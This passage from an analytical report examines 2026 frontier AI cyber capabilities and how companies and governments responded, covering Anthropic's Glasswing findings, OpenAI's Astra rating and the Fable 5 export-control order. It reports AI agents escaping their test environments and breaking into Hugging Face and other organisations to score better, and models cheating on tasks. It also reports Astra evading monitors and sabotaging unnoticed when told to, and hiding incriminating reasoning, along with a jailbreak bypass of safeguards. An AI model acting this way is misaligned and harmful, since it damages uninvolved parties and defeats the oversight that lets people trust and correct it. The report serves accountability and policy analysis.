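Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can reuse and which often depend on volunteers. By May, the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

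The people who maintain these projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, then followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) covers September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers November.

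| Date in 2026 | Open-source flaws | Number | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| June | All bugs that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | All findings, including those not yet reported | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | All findings, including those not yet reported | 37,966 | 217 |

The last two rows make the fix rate look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. As of September, they had received about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and the ledger listed 202 fixes, about 9 percent of that total. The ledger appears to be missing some fixes, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 at the time, which would raise the share to about 18 percent. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic,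 about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

Even with these corrections, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. The maintainers also judged the flaws less severe than Claude did. Among flaws that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

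The open-source figures are weak evidence about the partners' own code, which companies can assign paid staff to repair. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic got this figure from a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These flaws were confirmed but not necessarily repaired. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws could help attackers, but publishing how many flaws each partner has fixed would not.

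#### What would have happened without Glasswing

Software companies other than Anthropic were also fixing far more bugs in 2026. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, but Hackaday reported in October that the company credited the rise to bug hunting with language models in general. It is unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview.

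Other people were also finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. The team behind OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen AI tools find a bug that a different researcher later found independently. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Some of Glasswing's repairs would therefore have happened anyway. The overlap also makes early repair more valuable, because an attacker could have found those flaws too.

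Attackers seem to have used few of the 442 flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two, which it treats as a reason to doubt the claims of danger. But attacks on newly published flaws are rare in general. About 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 had reached the US government's list of exploited ones by mid-November. At that rate, a group of 442 would include about one. The low number could mean that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or that defenders repaired them in time.

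Anthropic has since replaced its small circle of partners with wider, tiered access for vetted security teams. In its own test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 cyberattack tasks for ordinary users and 46 of them for teams with the most restricted special access. The safeguards blocked nothing for teams approved to attack systems with permission, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards, so security at that level depends on whether Anthropic has vetted the right people.

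### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tied its security changes more closely to a dated assessment. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company reached this conclusion the night before.

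OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still paused.

It is harder to say what caused these changes because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for strengthening safeguards, but its details make it possible to partly separate their effects. Immediately after the break-in, before the Astra finding, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research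 clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored this access. It also paused some training for two weeks, which it later described as a response to the break-in. In response to the Astra finding, OpenAI added a rule that it would monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, not only in training and evaluations. It also put Astra, along with other cyber-related work, under the strictest security requirements.

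Some improvements were already under way. OpenAI had strengthened its defences against cyber misuse with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High, the level below Critical. It would probably have improved them again for Astra whatever the August assessment found.

OpenAI accepted research delays from the new measures and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Accepting these burdens made the warning more credible than a statement alone, although the break-in had given OpenAI its own reasons to accept some of them.

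On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) included expert tests in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had already restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, under the new requirements. The finding delayed Astra's release to September 3 and led OpenAI to limit the model's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

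#### Whether the new safeguards worked

OpenAI published some test results as well as a list of measures. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra complied with 8.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 41 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can give an attacker much more help when it does comply, so the danger did not necessarily fall as much as the compliance rate.

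OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result can't rule out rare failures, and neither can weeks of public use without incidents.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, but the monitoring became less dependable at the same time. Like Anthropic's monitors, OpenAI's partly rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was inclined to do this unprompted, and found it better behaved than Sol overall. Still, the extended monitoring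 added less protection than its wider coverage alone would suggest.

There is less evidence on theft. OpenAI's announcements list encryption, isolation and network limits, but give no figures on how often a skilled attacker could get past them. The measures may well be good, but the announcements don't show how much harder Astra became to steal.

### How often companies respond to outside evaluators

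Anthropic and OpenAI were acting on their own assessments of Mythos Preview and Astra. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how companies respond to problems that outsiders find. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding rested on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own policies.

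Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. They also found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

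Companies may have acted on some of the 154 serious findings, 86 percent of the total, that were counted as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Many repairs may happen before anyone publishes a report. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14.

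*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges the same weakness. It relies on public documents, so it probably underestimates what companies do. It also notes that a company can acknowledge a risk without taking effective measures against it. The Belfer count could likewise include documented responses that didn't work. Even when a company explicitly credits an evaluator for a change, that doesn't prove the evaluator caused it, because the company may have already planned the change.

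The study is stronger evidence about accountability, because it shows that for most serious findings the public could not learn from the company whether it had acted, and so could not press it to do more. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. Even without a new law, evaluators could start by repeating a failed test some months later, if the company still gave them access, and publishing whether the model still failed.

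## Government action after companies announced dangerous capabilities

Only a government, not an outside evaluator, can order a company to fix a dangerous model. In five prominent cases between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI said publicly that a model had, or might have, dangerous abilities. Only one case is known to have led to a government order, and Anthropic disputes that the order was justified.

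### Mythos Preview and the bank leaders

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large American banks about the model's hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they called the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and other banks to the Treasury at short notice, although many were already in town for another meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders about Mythos that Friday.

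The meeting came too early to be a response to public alarm. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes it to Anthropic's earlier talks with the government about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, so the officials probably acted on private notice. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented this as its own precaution. If Hassett was right, the government influenced the release without using any legal power.

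Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claim at that point. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that some people doubted the danger, but the companies in Project Glasswing and the government both seemed to think it was real. He thought the model was about as capable as its size and computing power would predict. Powell's presence at the meeting is further evidence that officials believed the warning. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that his presence signalled concern about the whole financial system, unconnected to the administration's disputes with Anthropic.

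The meeting was a quick response to a warning, aimed at organisations that could protect themselves. It was not an intervention, because it placed no new duty on Anthropic.

### Testing agreements and an unpublished framework

On May 5, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

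Mythos may explain why CAISI widened this programme, but the programme began before Mythos. CAISI had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. All of these agreements were voluntary. On May 11, CNA reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a mandatory review for the largest developers, with no government contracts for companies that failed it.

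The White House chose a much weaker measure and nearly abandoned it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned him that morning, concerned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a long review would be a real burden in a fast race, but thought it worth bearing. They warned that without a settled process, the government would respond to a serious cyber threat by improvising under pressure.

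Trump signed a revised order on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The cancelled draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry had wanted 14. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

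Mythos probably contributed to this order. Anthropic said on June 30 that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach, so the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention Bessent's "outsized" role in AI policy since Mythos. But the administration's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped draft in 2025, had already emphasized AI hacking, so the government might have acted anyway.

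#### What officials kept secret

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline and reviewed it with companies on August 4. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that companies were essentially relying on memory. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

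People familiar with the discussions have disclosed some of the framework's contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff have limited access to it. Models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, seem to fall outside the framework.

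Critics objected to the framework for different reasons. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules cannot govern such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who dislikes heavy regulation, considered the framework a de facto licensing system, more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had produced. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

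A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy. He argued that the government has no mature safety test to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at new abilities, and they would want to keep anything useful for cyber attack or defence private anyway.

This is a good reason to classify test questions and results, but not to hide which models qualify, who reviews them and how long a review takes. An attacker could do little with those facts, and developers need them to plan a release and to know whether their competitors face the same review.

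### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

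Three days later the government forced both models offline. This timeline combines Anthropic's statements, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Bessent that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
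| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

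Jassy raised the problem with White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else, and they suggested he tell Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out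 of proportion to the findings.

Anthropic and the administration were talking about different kinds of risk. Anthropic argued that the bypass added no marginal risk, because it gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer. The administration was more concerned with the underlying model. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a minor bypass matters because it suggests that someone could find a larger one. Extensive testing had not found a universal jailbreak, which was evidence against that possibility but couldn't rule it out.

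#### A doubtful legal power

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. The letter covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

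Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems with the order. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from any country. The department would also have to show that using Fable 5 counts as a "release" of its technology. Users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover.

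The department's rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. This weakens one reply the department could make, which is that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

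Officials also skipped much of the usual consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When a member of Congress asked about Jassy, Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, had asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

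Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe. But security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the classifier made the product slightly worse with little benefit to public safety.

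Anthropic's other commitments could matter more. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help with testing. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for them to test. It also promised computing power for government research and help in building a voluntary security standard for the industry. These promises partly replace a commitment to notify the government, which Anthropic later removed from its safety policy, but they appear in a blog post and have no deadlines.

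Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed four measures:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find it.

On June 12, such a scale would at least have given officials a common standard for judging Amazon's finding, though they could still have disagreed about what score justified an order. The first measure also counts only what a jailbreak adds to what available models can already do, so a jailbreak could score low even if every available model were dangerous.

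### Whether Anthropic's warnings caused the order

Sacks directly linked the order to Anthropic's warnings. In a post that the blogger Tsai (2026) quotes, he reminded readers that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and needed regulation. He concluded that the company had to patch any hole in Fable's safeguards, "big or small". Sacks was defending a decision the government had already made, so he may have picked a convenient argument. But the official who said other models fell below the Mythos bar reasoned in much the same way.

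But the warnings can't explain the timing, because officials had known about Mythos's abilities since at least April. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the June 9 release several times and that they had not objected. Officials acted one day after Jassy's call. The reported bypass is therefore the likelier trigger, and the way the controls ended also supports this explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. The administration lifted it after Anthropic produced the new classifier.

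The bypass doesn't explain why the order covered only Anthropic's models. If weaker models could produce the same results, officials who cared only about those results would have had to restrict those models too. A bypass is more alarming when people already believe the model behind the safeguards is exceptionally dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how Anthropic's warnings and the Amazon report could together lead officials to act when neither would be enough alone. Suppose officials act when the chance that safeguards fail, multiplied by the harm from a failure, exceeds 5. Anthropic's warnings lead them to put the harm at 100, but they first put the chance of failure at 2 percent, so the product is 2 and they do nothing. The Amazon report raises their estimate of the chance to 10 percent and the product to 10, so they act. For a model whose developer had given no such warning,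 they might put the harm at 20, and the same report would bring the product only to 2.

#### Foreign access

Security agencies had another reason to restrict the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, who draw partly on reporting by *The Washington Post*, the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

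The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier. Officials were therefore already considering the measure before Jassy called.

Concern about foreign access also explains better than the jailbreak does why the order was based on nationality. An American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily as a foreign one, so a nationality rule is a strange way to fix it. When the government first relaxed the controls, on June 26, it did so only for US organisations. But the problem of foreign access to Mythos involved only a small group of partners, and by itself gave officials little reason to withdraw Fable 5 from public use.

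#### Relations with the administration

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic later refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

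After the Fable 5 order, one administration official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the company might be able to resolve the dispute just by changing its attitude. Another official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. The two sides also disagree about what happened on June 12. Sacks says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

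Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google can't show whether the government's hostility to Anthropic was decisive in the Fable 5 order. According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials access to a new cybersecurity model before releasing it later that month. Neither company is known to have received an order. But both releases came after the Fable 5 order, when every developer had a strong reason to cooperate, and officials are not known to have received a similar report about either model.

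The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Amazon's report determined when the government acted, and the dispute over foreign access had already made export controls an obvious choice. Anthropic's warnings made a small bypass look serious, and its poor relations with officials made them less willing to accept its reassurances. The company's warnings therefore partly explain the order, but other events preceded it more directly.

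Officials believed Anthropic's warning that its model was dangerous but doubted its later claim that the bypass was minor. This is reasonable, because Anthropic profits from selling the model. A developer therefore can't expect a frank warning to make officials trust its later reassurances.

### High ratings that brought no order

No government is known to have restricted Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Nor is any government known to have restricted ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, after OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology two months later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier export control on a particular frontier model, so the US government probably did not impose one in either case.

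Both decisions were precautions taken under uncertainty, and both companies had already added the safeguards their policies called for, so even an official who fully believed the announcements would have had little left to demand. The political climate was also unfavourable to government action. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

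OpenAI's Astra model fits less well with the idea that a high stated risk brings government action. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later, and no public order stopped or delayed the release.

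OpenAI had given Astra the highest cyber rating in its policy, while Anthropic had said Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. If the stated level of risk had mattered most, Astra would have been the likelier target of government action.

Officials may still have influenced Astra's release in private. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning, long enough for most of a 30-day government review. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials tested Astra under it, asked for changes or approved the result. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A company that cooperates because of such a threat is not acting entirely voluntarily, even without an order.

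### The five cases and the six conditions

In the table, each of the six conditions for intervention is judged by what was known before the government's decision or, where no order followed, before the release.

| Condition | Opus 4 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Astra (Aug.–Sept. 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials believed the warning | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
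| Outsiders could check it | Partly | Partly | Partly, through partners | Yes, though they disagreed | Partly |
| Harm was near and concrete | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A legal power existed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, but officials used it | Doubtful, but with a precedent |
| Officials had a specific remedy | Little left to order | Little left to order | Little left to order | Yes: fix the bypass or withdraw | Little left to order |
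| Government would accept the harm from acting | No sign | No sign | No sign | Yes, for 18 days | No sign |
| Known intervention | None | None | None | Export-control order | None before release |

Government intervention plausibly requires officials to believe the warning, but belief wasn't sufficient. Bessent and Powell believed the Mythos warning strongly enough to call in the banks, yet the government issued no order. Near and concrete harm may also be necessary, but it wasn't sufficient either. It was present in all three cyber cases and absent in the two biology cases, but only one of the cyber cases led to an intervention.

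The evidence supports only a weaker version of the condition about checking, in which an outside claim that officials trusted was enough, whether or not anyone had tested it thoroughly. A report from another company seems to have influenced officials more than anything Anthropic had published, which suggests that outside confirmation matters. But officials acted within a day, before independent experts had agreed on what the report showed. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later judged even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

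In practice, officials needed less legal power than the theory requires. They needed only a claim to power plausible enough that the company would comply. The company took the models offline within hours of receiving a single letter, long before any court could decide whether the letter was lawful. The export-control statute dates from 2018, so officials could have tried the same argument in all five cases, and the statute's existence can't explain why they acted in only one.

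The last condition fits the evidence worst. On May 21, Trump postponed a voluntary review because it might slow American companies in their race with China. On June 12, his administration withdrew the best models of Anthropic, a leading American company. Under the theory, an expensive restriction on a domestic leader during intense foreign competition would be strong evidence against this condition, and the withdrawal came close to that. The condition could be defended on the grounds that the government was willing to hurt Anthropic in particular, and only briefly. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also created some political pressure by calling for mandatory testing in May. But if willingness can change within three weeks and differ between companies, it is hard to measure before the government acts, so the condition predicts very little.

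Governments may step in mainly when a developer's own response looks inadequate, whatever level of risk the developer has stated. The six conditions leave out this factor. In the four cases without an order, the developer had already restricted the model or added safeguards that officials accepted or did not publicly challenge. In the Fable 5 case, officials believed that a safeguard had failed and that the company would not act on it.

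#### Why five cases cannot establish the cause

This explanation fits all five cases, but so do many others. The Fable 5 case was the only one with an order. It was also the only one with a call from Amazon's chief executive, a dispute over foreign partners or a recent fight with the Pentagon, and any of these could explain the difference.

Some perfect matches would also appear by luck. Suppose an investigator checks 20 irrelevant features, each equally likely to be present or absent in every case. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of being present in the Fable 5 case and absent from the other four, so the chance that at least one of the 20 fits this pattern is about 47 percent.

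Anthropic's warning about Mythos shaped how officials saw Fable 5, and the Fable 5 order may have changed how OpenAI handled Astra. All five cases involve only two companies and one US administration. Any entry marked "none" could be wrong if there were secret dealings.

More detail about the Fable 5 decision would help more than another theory. Kessler said the order rested on a government evaluation, but did not say when officials carried it out. If they finished it before Jassy's call, Anthropic's stated capabilities and the dispute over foreign access would look like more important reasons for the order. If they started it afterwards, the order would look much more like a response to Amazon's report.

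## Responses to incidents, and what disclosure laws added

In all five cases, officials were reacting to what a model might do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and other intrusions soon came to light. These incidents allow a rough comparison of how governments respond to stated risks and to actual damage. The Hugging Face breach also tested new laws that require developers to report incidents.

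### The incidents and the warnings before them

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Agents built on these models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that nobody seems to have expressly told the agents to do this.

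KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Both companies disclosed the attack quickly, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

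Earlier assessments had warned of similar behaviour in general terms. METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and its May review of four companies had warned of small rogue deployments. Some people had dismissed examples of cheating as contrived. Arnold and Llerena note that the breach seemed more real to many observers because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

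On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before the disclosure. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in June, after the first intrusion but before it knew of any.

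A third case became public without the developer's help. In May, AI agents hijacked a German website, and about four months later Reuters linked them to OpenAI. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February, but that rating described what the models could do and did not estimate how often they would attack someone unprompted.

The public learned of these incidents from a victim, from a company that checked its old tests after a rival's scandal, and from journalists. Victims and reporters may have missed others, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often such intrusions happen.

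### Responses in the United States and Britain

Between August and early December, inquiries and promises followed, but none of the main responses imposed a new legal duty on a developer.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | California lawmakers question state officials about the breach | None |
| By September | California's attorney general and a US senator open inquiries into OpenAI | No new duty, though an inquiry can lead to legal action |
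| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| October 4 | President Trump names the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" | None |
| November 5 | The US Justice Department announces its own AI task force | Coordinates the enforcement of existing law |
| November 18 | A House of Commons committee calls for an AI safety law | A recommendation |
| November 30 | Britain's prime minister announces a Cabinet committee on AI | None |
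| December 3 | The companies agree on dates for parts of the accord | Voluntary |

#### Inquiries and the employees' letter

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also responded by signing a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for slower development. They knew the systems more directly than most officials did, though Mission Local's account doesn't show how many had changed their minds because of the breach.

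Attorney General Rob Bonta announced California's investigation. Axios reported that members of Congress had demanded important records from OpenAI with little success by September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach therefore can't have caused the inquiry, although it may have changed what investigators looked for. CNA explains that the FTC can pursue a company that hides known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. This means a published assessment could become evidence in a case.

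#### The White House accord and the task forces

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

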